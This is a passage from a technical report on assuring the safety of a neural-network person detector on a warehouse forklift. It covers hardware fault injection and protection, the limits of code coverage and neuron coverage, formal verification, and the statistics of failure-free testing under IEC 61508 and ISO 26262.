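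Dividing the faults into groups can considerably reduce the number of injections needed. Suppose all the dangerous flips were in the top exponent bit. That bit accounts for one in 32 possible flips, so if 0.1% of all flips were dangerous, 3.2% of the flips in that bit would be. Engineers could estimate that share to within a tenth of its value with about 11,600 injections. They would also have to check the other 31 positions, where about 29,000 injections without a dangerous outcome would show, with 95% confidence, that those positions add less than a tenth to the total. The two groups together need about 41,000 injections instead of 383,000. To get the overall figure, the engineers weight each group's result by the group's share of possible faults, as pollsters do with age groups. This approach is called stratified sampling. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier,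 Powell and Ariat, 1999) applied it to fault-tolerant computers before modern neural networks existed.

Grouping also matters if the engineers want to know which layers to protect. Ruospo and colleagues argue that a random sample from the whole network can give its overall failure share but not the shares of its layers. In ResNet-20, such a sample put only 27 faults in the first layer. They compared four ways of sampling with the exhaustive results, each planned for a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence:

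| How faults were sampled in ResNet-20 | Injections | Share of all faults | Average error margin per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the whole network | 16,625 | 0.1% | 1.57 points |
| Separately for each layer | 307,650 | 1.8% | 0.19 points |
| Separately for each bit position in each layer, with *p* = 0.5 | 4,885,760 | 28.4% | 0.06 points |
| The same, with *p* set for each bit position | 207,837 | 1.2% | 0.08 points |

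For the last row, they estimated each bit's *p* from how much flipping it would change the network's weights on average. Flipping the lowest digit bits changes the weights very little, so those bits need few injections. The method also worked on a larger classifier, MobileNetV2, when they injected 0.55% of all possible faults. Both networks used 32-bit floating-point weights and the same set of small images, so engineers would need to recheck the estimates of *p* for a network with another number format.

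### How vulnerable networks are to soft errors

According to clause 9.4.4 of TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards edition reproduces, deep neural networks have low vulnerability to soft errors. The 2017 study by Li and colleagues, one of two works the clause cites as evidence, supports this claim for some designs and contradicts it for others.

In AlexNet, 0.38% of the faults injected into the arithmetic circuits changed the top answer when the network used 32-bit floating-point numbers, compared with 7.19% for one of the fixed-point formats tested. A fixed-point format reserves a set number of bits for the whole-number part. This one reserved 21, enough for values up to about two million, although AlexNet's activations stayed below 700. The unused high bits are a hazard because flipping one of those bits can produce an enormous number. In a similar network, CaffeNet, flipping bit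 30 caused silent corruption in 26.65% of cases with this format, but in 0.22% with a format that reserved only five bits for whole numbers.

Even a low probability of corruption per fault can produce an unacceptable failure rate if the memory is large. ISO 26262 limits the whole chip to 10 FIT, and the accelerator is only part of the chip. The Eyeriss memories alone came to about 157 FIT with ConvNet. They came to about 3 FIT with AlexNet, but this figure may be too low, because the published rates for the small local memories are about eight times lower than the listed sizes imply. The accelerator has 1,344 local memories for weights, each of 3.52 kilobytes. With AlexNet's corruption probability of 3.17%, these should contribute about 24 FIT, so AlexNet also exceeds the limit if the listed sizes are right. Li and colleagues concluded that an accelerator without protection can exceed the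 limit, so their study is weak support for treating soft errors as a minor problem.

More recent experiments cover transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Chai and colleagues injected faults into six language models with between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100 GPU. One flipped bit caused a crash or a wrong output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flipped bits did so in 85.6%. Most of the single-bit failures were crashes. When the flipped bit was in a low position, about 17% of runs ended in a detected error and fewer than 1% in silent corruption. At bit 30, the top exponent bit, silent corruption rose to 23.4% for GPT2 and 24.2% for Llama 3.2. With 500 runs per model and bit position, a share below 1% is fewer than five runs, so small differences between the low bits mean little, but the increase at bit 30 is far too large to be chance.

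These results are fairly reassuring for a machine that stops when its processor crashes. They are less reassuring about the method suggested in clause 9.4.4, injecting faults into individual weights as a proxy for hardware faults. Changing a weight can't corrupt an address, but corrupted addresses caused most of the crashes, and Chai and colleagues traced 11% of the 200 silent corruptions they examined to address errors. A campaign that injects faults only into weights would miss these cases and give no evidence that the watchdog catches the crashes.

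The effects of a soft error can last longer in a language model than in an image classifier, even if the error affects only one activation. The model feeds each token back into its next calculation, so one wrong token can change the rest of the answer. In the forklift, the error normally doesn't carry over to the next image unless the fault is in a weight. Huang and colleagues injected faults into three language models on 13 tasks and found that the models were more vulnerable in the early stages, when they read the prompt and produce the first token, than in later ones.

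Permanent faults don't clear in this way, and the clause's statement about soft errors doesn't cover them. Ruospo and colleagues tested permanent faults in stored weights, but none of these experiments included a permanently faulty multiplier. One multiplier may contribute to thousands of results per image, so a fault in it may act more like many simultaneous faults than like one. The increase from 21.7% to 85.6% with eight flipped bits suggests that networks tolerate several faults much less well than one, although those flips were temporary and at random locations. Engineers who need a figure for the forklift's multipliers would have to inject a permanent multiplier fault.

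### Protecting the accelerator

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each word of data, which typically let it correct one flipped bit and detect two. On Eyeriss with ConvNet, the memories contributed about 157 FIT and the arithmetic circuits only 0.84 FIT, so perfect correction in the memories would remove more than 99% of the total. But Li and colleagues warn that error correction may add high overhead in the small local memories, because the accelerator reads only a few bits from them at a time and shorter words need proportionally more check bits.

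The designers can also limit the range of the activations. Li and colleagues recorded the smallest and largest values in each layer while the network ran without faults, extended both limits by 10%, and treated any value outside them as an error. In AlexNet's first layer, values ran from about −692 to 663, so the limits became about −761 and 729. A value of 6.8 × 10³⁷ is then easy to catch. They injected 180,000 faults into three networks, and the limits caught 92.5% of those that would have caused silent corruption. That is close to the 90% diagnostic coverage of the forklift's processor, but the benefit varied widely between number formats. The limits reduced the accelerator's failure rate by 96% with 32-bit floating point, from 8.55 to 0.35 FIT, and by 70% with 16-bit, from 2.63 to 0.79 FIT.

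The limits also flagged harmless faults, in about 10% of all injections. In the forklift, each such flag would cause a needless stop, but only after a real hardware fault, which is rare. The technique helps little when a number format has almost no spare range, because a corrupted value then looks much like a normal one. Li and colleagues left out ConvNet and two narrow fixed-point formats for this reason.

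For faults in the arithmetic circuits, they considered strengthening the latches, the small circuits that hold a bit between steps. The strongest design stores three copies of each bit and takes 3.5 times the area of an ordinary latch. Since only a few bit positions cause most silent corruption, a designer can reserve the strongest latches for those. They calculated that a mixture of designs would reduce the latches' failure rate a hundredfold while increasing latch area by 20% to 25%.

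A checksum can test a whole matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a network's running time. Suppose a layer multiplies a matrix of weights *W* by a matrix of inputs *X*:

W = [1 2; 3 4], X = [5 6; 7 8], W × X = [19 22; 43 50]

The semicolons separate rows. The columns of *W* add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying this pair by *X* gives 62 and 72. These must equal the column totals of the result, 19 + 43 and 22 + 50. If a flipped bit turns the 50 into 114, the second column adds up to 136 and the check fails. For large matrices, the check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

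If the developers calculate the column totals of *W* in advance, the check also detects a weight that changes later in memory. It can't detect an input that was already wrong when the multiplication began, because both sides of the comparison use the same wrong input. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even without a fault, so the check needs a tolerance. The check misses errors within the tolerance, but the experiments on bit positions suggest that these seldom change the answer.

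Huang and colleagues propose using checksums only in the layers of a language model that output as many values as they take in, or fewer, because they found that layers which output more values dampen errors, while layers which output fewer amplify them. They also suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the results, since an error there can affect everything that follows. A single soft error is unlikely to corrupt both attempts in the same way, but a permanently faulty multiplier could if both calculations used it.

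## Qualitative techniques and what happens to them with trained networks

Checksums and error-correcting memory protect against hardware that stops working as designed, but not against mistakes in the design itself. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. The chip used a lookup table to work out the digits of each quotient, and a few entries were 0 when they should have been 2. It calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. This was a systematic failure, so a second Pentium would have given the same wrong answer.

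Intel and IBM disagreed about how often the mistake would matter. Intel estimated that it would affect one in nine billion divisions of random numbers, or a typical spreadsheet user once in 27,000 years. IBM made different assumptions about how many divisions people did and with which numbers, and estimated that it would affect a user once every 24 days.

Engineers use qualitative techniques to prevent and find such mistakes in both chips and programs. For a trained network, several of the best-established techniques examine only the program that runs the network, not what the network has learned.

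### From hazards to tested code

A hazard analysis identifies how a system could hurt someone. HAZOP, a common method, combines each signal or action with guide words such as "no", "late" and "part of". For the forklift's brake command, "no" could mean that the command never arrives, "late" that it arrives after the collision, and "part of" that it reaches the brake on only one side. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) resembles the FMEDA of the forklift's processor but doesn't have to include failure rates. Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from the accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

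The results become safety requirements. Engineers link each requirement to the code that fulfils it and to the tests that check it, a practice called traceability. The links reveal requirements that nobody has implemented or tested, and code that fulfils no requirement. The forklift's software loses the brake command if a low-battery warning arrives in the same millisecond. If the hazard analysis had considered simultaneous messages, it could have led to a requirement that the brake command always take priority, and to a test of that requirement.

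Other people then read the code. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, makes code review mandatory at every SIL. It ranks four kinds of review by rigour: review by one colleague, review by several colleagues, a walk-through in which the author takes part, and a formal inspection in which the author gives only an introductory briefing. Before the review, developers run static analysis, which examines a program without executing it. It can find a variable that the program reads before giving it a value, or a line that can never run.

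Coding rules ban or restrict constructs that often lead to mistakes. They may limit pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses, or require the program to reserve all its memory at the start so that it can't run out later. Even correct code can change when a compiler translates it for the chip. Suppose the forklift's software writes a number to memory and reads it back to check that the memory works. An optimising compiler, which changes code to make it run faster, may delete the check on the assumption that the two numbers are equal. The 61508 Association warns that optimising compilers tend to remove code that seems to have no function, and it advises developers to switch optimisation off or keep it as low as feasible.

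### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Suppose the forklift's ordinary software applies the brake when A and (B or C) is true, where

- A means that the forklift is moving;
- B means that the network reports a person;
- C means that a self-check has failed.

Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every line, and one test that applies the brake is enough for that. Branch coverage requires the decision to come out both ways, which takes two tests. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is stricter. In the definition from aviation certifiers that EEJournal (2011) reproduces, the tests must also show that each condition independently affects the outcome. Four tests achieve this:

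| Test | A: moving | B: person reported | C: self-check failed | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and give different outcomes, so A affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Three tests would not be enough, because if one pair differed only in A and another only in B, the remaining pair would differ in both and could not isolate C. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 such tests. For ten conditions, 11 tests can be enough, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024.

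The additional tests catch mistakes that full branch coverage can miss. If the programmer typed "and" instead of "or", the forklift would brake only if A, B and C were all true. A tester who tried all three conditions true and then all three false would achieve full branch coverage but miss the mistake. Test 1 would expose it, because the forklift should brake and doesn't. NASA requires 100% MC/DC for its safety-critical code.

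Full coverage still leaves some mistakes undetected. If the forklift should brake when the camera image is out of date, but nobody wrote code for this, the tests can cover every existing line and miss the omission. They can also run both the brake command and the low-battery warning without the two arriving in the same millisecond, and so miss a fault that occurs only when they do.

### Recommendations graded by SIL

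IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, lists techniques in tables and grades each one for each SIL. "R" means recommended, "HR" highly recommended, and a dash means no recommendation either way. IEC (1997) already used the scheme in a draft from before the first edition:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding standard | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Functional and black-box testing | HR | HR | HR | HR |
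| Static analysis | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Limited use of pointers | – | R | HR | HR |
| Structure-based testing | R | R | HR | HR |
| Probabilistic testing | – | R | R | HR |
| Formal proof | – | R | R | HR |

Black-box tests check outputs against requirements without looking at the code. Probabilistic testing is the standard's name for testing software statistically.

The 2010 edition divides structure-based testing into levels of coverage. The software company Qt notes that it highly recommends statement coverage from SIL 2 upwards. The edition highly recommends branch coverage from SIL 3 and MC/DC only at SIL 4. The forklift's software is at SIL 2, so it has to meet a lower expectation than NASA's.

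Developers may leave out even a "highly recommended" technique, but they have to justify their choice, and the assessor decides whether the alternative is adequate. The 2010 edition also grades how rigorously developers apply a technique on a three-step scale, which the 61508 Association reproduces. R1 covers work with few or no objective acceptance criteria, such as black-box testing based on judgement. R2 requires objective criteria, such as a coverage target, and R3 requires systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. The standard suggests R1 for SIL 1 and 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest available rigour for SIL 4.

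No formula converts these grades into failures per hour. Two teams can follow the same tables with equal care, and one may leave a fault that causes a failure every week while the other leaves one that causes a failure every century. Even the number of remaining faults would not determine the failure rate, because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Adams (1984), in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, analysed failure records of IBM software and found that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of use, so removing all of those faults would hardly change the failure rate.

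ISO 26262 relies on the same reasoning. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe the standard's principle as reducing the remaining risk to an acceptable level through adequate rigour in development. They count 83 software methods in it and note that its approach does not centre on measuring error rates.

### Evidence that the techniques reduce faults

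The evidence for individual techniques is uneven. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MC/DC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tested the satellite's attitude-control software, first with tests based on the requirements and then with tests added to achieve MC/DC. The added tests found important errors that the requirements-based tests had missed. This is direct evidence that MC/DC can help, though it comes from a single program.

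Code coverage shows developers which code they have not tested, but even 100% coverage does not show that the tests are good. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and measured how many artificial faults each suite detected. Larger suites achieved more coverage and found more faults, but among suites of the same size, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the share of faults found.

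For coding rules, the results can even be unfavourable. *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2008) compared breaches of MISRA C, a widely used set of rules for C, with the locations of known faults in an industrial program. The program breached 72 rules. Breaches of only nine of them pointed to faulty lines significantly better than chance, and breaches of 29 never pointed to a faulty line. Because any change to a program can introduce a new fault, Boogerd and Moonen warned that following all the rules might have made this program less reliable. One program can't settle the value of the rules in general, but complying with every rule does not by itself show that software contains fewer faults.

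### Full coverage of an almost untested network

The program that runs a trained network can be very short. For a simple network, most of it looks like this:

```
for each layer:
    for each neuron in the layer:
        total = bias
        for each input to the neuron:
            total = total + weight × input
        if total < 0:
            total = 0
        pass total to the next layer
if final score > threshold:
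    report a person
```

A neuron here is one weighted sum, and the bias is another number that training adjusts. A single image executes every line in the loops. It normally also takes both branches of "if total < 0", because some of the network's many neurons produce a negative total and others don't. Two images, one of a person the network detects and one of an aisle it reports as clear, therefore achieve full statement and branch coverage. They also achieve full MC/DC, because each decision has only one condition.

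These two tests provide almost no evidence of how the network handles people in dim light, people carrying boxes or people behind pallets. What the network learned is stored in its weights, which the program treats as data. If someone replaced all the weights with random numbers, the code would not change, and processing one image would still execute almost all of it.

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that ten random test inputs executed all the code of every network they tried but activated at most about a third of the neurons.

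Clause 9.2 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, explains that this problem arises less with ordinary software because the structure of the code corresponds to some degree to the structure of the problem it solves. For example, a requirement to brake when a self-check fails has its own condition in the program, so a test that covers the condition also tests the requirement. Most data-driven AI lacks this correspondence. The forklift's network has no separate branch for crouching people that a tester could mark as covered.

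### Which techniques carry over

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the technique tables of IEC 61508-3 row by row and judges most entries applicable to AI. Its conclusions look more favourable than they are for the forklift, because a note limits the annex to Class I. This class contains AI elements that can comply with existing functional safety standards. Networks that recognise people usually belong to Class II, where developers can't show full compliance but can compensate with other methods. The annex remains useful because it separates the supporting code, such as the libraries that do the arithmetic, from the model itself. Applied to the forklift, this division gives roughly the following result:

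| Technique | Code that runs the network | What the network has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and failure analysis | carries over | carries over, and extends to the data and training |
| Traceability | carries over | reaches the data and tests, but not individual weights |
| Reviews | carry over | work for images, labels and training settings, but not for weights |
| Coding rules and static analysis | carry over | mostly fail |
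| Structural coverage | carries over | fails |
| Black-box tests of typical and boundary cases | carry over | help to choose tests, but each result covers less |
| Retesting only what changed | carries over | fails after retraining |

Hazard analysis remains the most applicable to trained networks because it concerns what the forklift does to people, whatever technology it uses. TR 5469 also suggests applying FMEA to the training process to find sources of bias and limitation. For the forklift, the failure modes would include wrong labels, missing images from the night shift, and the same image appearing in both the training and test data.

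Traceability has limits when applied to a trained network. "Detect all people" is easy to write as a requirement, but TR 5469 questions whether anyone could define every case, such as a person in a wheelchair. It also describes a partial solution from existing standards for person-detecting sensors, which break the function into measurable steps. For example, a certain number of pixels must return a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can trace and test such a requirement regardless of how the sensor's software works, but it doesn't define what counts as a person.

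Black-box testing is harder to apply to trained networks. Testers of ordinary software divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, test one member of each group, and then test values at the boundaries. If the forklift's software compares the battery voltage with a limit, every voltage well above the limit takes the same path through the code, so one test can represent them all. The annex lists this method as applicable to AI, but Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, conclude that it cannot be applied to statistical machine learning. Testers can still use groups such as "crouching in dim light" to make sure they include such scenes. But the network may detect one crouching person and miss the next, so testers cannot infer from one passed test that it would pass the rest of the group.

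Retraining also undermines the usual practice of correcting one module, then retesting it and the modules that depend on it. When developers add images of crouching people and retrain the network, the training algorithm can change every weight, and the network may get worse at detecting people carrying boxes. This is the non-separability of behaviour described in Clause 9.2, which means that each measure against one risk can affect the measures against others. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that developers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining. Retraining may also become necessary without any fault in the original work because, according to the clause, conditions can drift away from those in the training data, for example if the warehouse introduces new uniforms.

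Salay and Czarnecki put figures on the loss for ISO 26262. They considered two obstacles, a missing specification and a model that engineers can't interpret. For each obstacle they judged which methods still applied, counting highly recommended methods twice as heavily as recommended ones:

| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable model | 50% | 52% |
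| A specification, but no interpretable model | 26% | 97% |

The forklift's network faces both obstacles. A method remains usable only if neither obstacle rules it out, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain. These percentages depend on yes-or-no judgements about each method, and they do not measure the share of faults that the remaining methods would find. They do support the broader conclusion that reviews and analysis are affected more than testing when nobody can interpret the model.

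All these problems concern the network alone. TR 5469 includes an example similar to the forklift, a mobile platform that carries materials around a warehouse and stops when a neural network's output indicates a safety violation. Only the network and the depth image it produces fall outside the existing standards, and engineers can validate the remaining components as usual.

### Neuron coverage

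Researchers have tried to adapt the techniques that fail. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 and compared them with the goals of IEC 61508-3. Measuring the completeness of tests was one of five main themes. None of the papers focused on defence against common-cause failure, which the forklift would need if a second network were meant to catch the first one's mistakes.

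The best-known replacement for code coverage is neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced in *DeepXplore*. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Their tool altered images to activate new neurons while making several networks trained for the same task disagree. A disagreement means at least one network is wrong, so the tool can find errors without a human label for each new image. It found thousands of errors this way but can't detect a mistake that all the networks share.

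A detector with only two neurons shows what full neuron coverage can miss. Let *f* be the brightness of a figure and *b* the brightness of the background, each from 0 for black to 1 for white. The two neurons calculate

h₁ = max(0, f − b) and h₂ = max(0, b − f)

and the detector reports a person if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 0.5. A person in a white coat in front of dark shelves, with *f* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, gives h₁ = 0.8. A person in dark clothes in front of a white wall, with *f* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9, gives h₂ = 0.8. The detector passes both tests, and together they activate both neurons, so neuron coverage is 100%. But it misses a person in grey overalls in front of a grey door, with *f* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4, because the total is only 0.1. Full coverage shows that each neuron has been active, but not that the network weighs their outputs correctly in every combination.

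In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether higher neuron coverage tends to produce better tests. They modified two standard methods for generating misleading images to also increase neuron coverage. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and led the networks to favour some categories over others. A developer who aims for high neuron coverage could therefore end up with worse tests.

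Later work supports the same conclusion for neuron coverage as Pei and colleagues defined it and for its close variants. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated earlier experiments and added a larger network and higher-resolution images. Coverage-guided methods were again less effective at finding defects than methods that used the network's gradients, which show how changes to the input would alter the output. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) had more success with a measure of how a whole layer's outputs are distributed. This measure correlated with the diversity of the tests, so it may help developers notice that their images are too similar, but it does not give the probability that the forklift will fail to detect someone.

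### Formal verification of networks

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a defined set, whereas testing checks one input at a time. For example, the two-neuron detector could be verified for all scenes with a light figure (*f* between 0.8 and 1) in front of a dark background (*b* between 0 and 0.2). There are infinitely many such scenes, but in all of them *f* − *b* is at least 0.6, so h₁ + h₂ is also at least 0.6 and the detector reports a person.

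Proofs become harder when the verifier has to keep track of how neurons depend on each other. Suppose engineers want to prove that the detector never stops the forklift for an evenly lit wall, where *f* and *b* are both between 0.35 and 0.65. Each neuron's output is at most 0.3. Adding the two limits gives 0.6, which is above the threshold, so this method can't prove the property. The property is still true because the two neurons are never active together. To prove it, the verifier checks *f* ≥ *b* and *f* < *b* separately and finds that the total is at most 0.3 in each case.

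Each neuron that can be either active or inactive may double the number of cases to check, so 300 such neurons could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Verification tools avoid most of them by calculating tighter limits and splitting into cases only where necessary. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) handled networks with 300 neurons that gave advice for avoiding aircraft collisions. The networks' inputs were a few numbers, such as the distance, speed and direction of the other aircraft, so the researchers could state meaningful properties, for example that the network must advise a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They proved some properties and found counterexamples to others.

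Tools have since handled much larger networks, although the size they can manage depends on how much the input may vary. In 2022, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The tasks for this network allowed anything from a change to a single pixel to small changes to all 150,528 input values, and the leading tools solved some of them.

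*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) applies a statistical method to large networks. The method classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common answer, and certifies with high confidence that small changes to the image will not alter that answer. For a large image classifier, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified correct answers for 49% of the test images against changes with a Euclidean size of up to 0.5. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values alters each by about 0.13% of its range, which is less than one step of brightness in an ordinary image file.

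For the forklift, choosing a property to prove is a more serious problem than the size of the network. In the two-neuron detector, engineers can describe a light figure with two ranges of brightness, but nobody has a formula for all images that contain a person. Engineers can instead state that small changes to a particular image must not alter the answer. A proof of this covers slight noise in that image, but not the same person turning sideways, which changes many pixels by large amounts, or the next person who steps into the aisle. If the network misses the person in the original image, the proof may show only that it also misses them in the slightly changed versions.

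The National Academies reach a similar conclusion about proofs that a network resists deliberate manipulation. They write that such proofs cover only highly restrictive kinds of attack and that the methods do not scale to large, deep networks, so verification has to rely on testing, including tests that estimate error rates. The competition results qualify the point about network size, but only for small changes to the input.

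## Statistical testing by failure-free operation

The forklift's developers can estimate how often it will fail to stop for someone by running it in a warehouse, with a supervisor ready to cut the power, and counting the failures. Proofs and code coverage can't give them that rate. Suppose the forklift encounters 1,000 people and stops for all of them. A forklift that fails to stop for one person in 2,000, which is 50 times the limit of one in 100,000, would have about a 60% chance of the same record. A short formula gives the number of failure-free encounters the developers need, but it holds only under conditions that are hard to meet, and engineers still disagree about whether it should apply to software at all.

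### Why a program with fixed behaviour has a failure probability

The forklift's software always responds in the same way to the same encounter, if it starts from the same state. The standard comparison, which Ladkin and Littlewood trace to the mathematician Bernoulli, is with an urn of black and white balls. The colours never change, but a person drawing a ball can't tell which colour will come out. If 50 balls in ten million are black, and the person puts each ball back before drawing again, the probability of drawing black is 0.000005 every time. For the forklift, each ball is a possible encounter, and the black balls are the encounters in which it fails to stop. People's movements around the warehouse determine which encounter comes next.

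A series of such draws is a Bernoulli process if the probability stays the same and no draw affects another. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used this model for control programs that process new inputs many times a second. If a program receives *K* inputs an hour and fails on each with probability *p*, the probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is

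1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

The approximation has the same form as the formula for random failures of the forklift's processor, with *Kp* as the failure rate. Unlike the processor's rate, *Kp* depends on the mix of inputs at each site, as with the low-battery fault.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the forklift is just at the limit and misses one person in 100,000. It then has a probability of 0.99999 of stopping in each encounter, and of 0.99999ⁿ of stopping in *n* encounters in a row. This is about 37% for 100,000 encounters and 5% for 300,000. A forklift worse than the limit would have an even smaller chance of a perfect record. If the developers observe 300,000 encounters without a failure, they can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the forklift meets its limit. The exact number comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05:

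n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) = 299,572

Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small, the required number is about three divided by the target. The same rule works for hours. With a constant failure rate λ, the probability of no failure in *T* hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when *T* is about 3 ÷ λ. For the forklift's limit of 0.000001 per hour, that is 3 million hours, or about 342 years for one vehicle running round the clock. The two results agree because, at 0.1 encounters an hour, the forklift meets 300,000 people in 3 million hours. A thousand forklifts could accumulate those hours in about four months. For 99% confidence, the three becomes 4.6.

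The 95% describes the test procedure. If developers applied the procedure to many forklifts that were worse than the limit, at most one in 20 would pass. A particular forklift that has passed doesn't necessarily have a 95% probability of being good enough, because that probability also depends on how likely the forklift was to be good enough before the test.

A good forklift can easily fail the test. One that misses a person in 200,000 encounters is twice as good as it needs to be, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 encounters without a miss. Even at one miss in a million, the chance is only 74%. Developers can allow for some failures if they accept a longer test:

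| Failures allowed | Encounters needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |

They have to choose a row before they start. If they planned for no failures and extended the test whenever one occurred, a bad forklift would have several chances to pass, and the total risk of accepting it would exceed 5%.

### The table in IEC 61508

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 applies this calculation to existing software with a record of use. The annex is guidance and not a requirement. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce its table of the failure-free history needed for each safety integrity level:

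| Level | Demands, 95% | Demands, 99% | Hours, 95% | Hours, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million | 460 million |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 1 | 300 | 460 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

Their copy has 460,000 hours in the last cell. This must be a misprint, since 99% confidence can't require fewer hours than 95%, and the formula gives 4.6 million.

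The forklift's stop is a SIL 2 function, but the table requires 30 million hours, ten times the 3 million calculated above. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains that the table uses the stricter end of the SIL 2 range, 0.0000001 failures per hour. This may be a precaution, or it may reserve 90% of the allowed failure rate for other parts of the safety function. Ladkin and Littlewood's tables use the lenient end, so they require only a tenth as many hours.

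Choosing the wrong column would be a much more serious mistake. A developer who looked up SIL 2 in the demands columns, which are for rarely used functions, would stop after 3,000 encounters. That supports a claim of only one missed person in 1,000. At 0.1 encounters an hour, this means one dangerous failure every 10,000 hours, which is a hundred times the rate allowed for the forklift.

The confidence level is also a choice. ISO 26262 accepts 70% for this kind of evidence, which would reduce the forklift's 3 million hours to 1.2 million. But a forklift exactly at the limit would then have a 30% chance of passing.

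### What the calculation assumes

The encounters in the test must follow the operational profile. If one person in 100 crouches but nobody crouches in the test, the forklift could fail to detect every crouching person and still pass the test without a failure. Its true failure probability would be at least one in 100, a thousand times the limit. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the test and operational profiles be identical. They describe critical software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into a maintenance mode. The supplier's operating records would usually leave that mode out, so a customer whose equipment produced the combination would see failures that it could not have predicted from the records. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to calculate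 a bound when the test profile differs from the operational one, which helps with differences that the testers know about.

The encounters must also be independent. Hundreds of camera images of one person crossing the aisle count as one encounter. If 20 employees each walk in front of the forklift 15,000 times, the total is 300,000 encounters, but the test shows little about how the forklift responds to anyone else. The software's memory can also link one encounter to the next. A program that gradually runs out of memory is more likely to fail at the end of a shift than at the beginning, so its failure probability isn't constant.

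Testers have to notice every failure. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* lists a perfect test oracle, which reports a failure if and only if there is one, among the assumptions behind a failure-free claim. If the forklift's testers notice only half of its misses, 300,000 apparently perfect encounters support a limit of one in 50,000 instead of one in 100,000. A miss can be hard to notice when, for example, the forklift stops for a pallet just as a person it has not detected steps out from behind the pallet. Customer records are even less reliable. Analog Devices points out that users tolerate software glitches, often don't report harmless ones, and may have units in storage that the manufacturer counts as running.

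Finally, the software must stay the same. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without a failure with one that fails ten times in the same period and has each fault corrected. Neither has a known fault at the end, but they would expect the second to reveal more faults in the next 10,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that there is no upper limit on the harm a bad correction can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in the corrected program seems to be a long run without failures. If the forklift's developers retrain the network after 290,000 perfect encounters, then strictly speaking the count goes back to zero.

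### The dispute over software reliability

Daniels and Tudor think that these assumptions are so rarely true that the method is misleading. Software either meets its specification or doesn't, in their view, and a Bernoulli process is the wrong model for most programs because the probability of success changes from one run to the next. They give two simple examples:

- A program adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter can't go above 65,535, and the next run resets it to zero and produces a wrong result. The first 65,535 runs are perfect, and the next is certain to fail.
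- A program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020.

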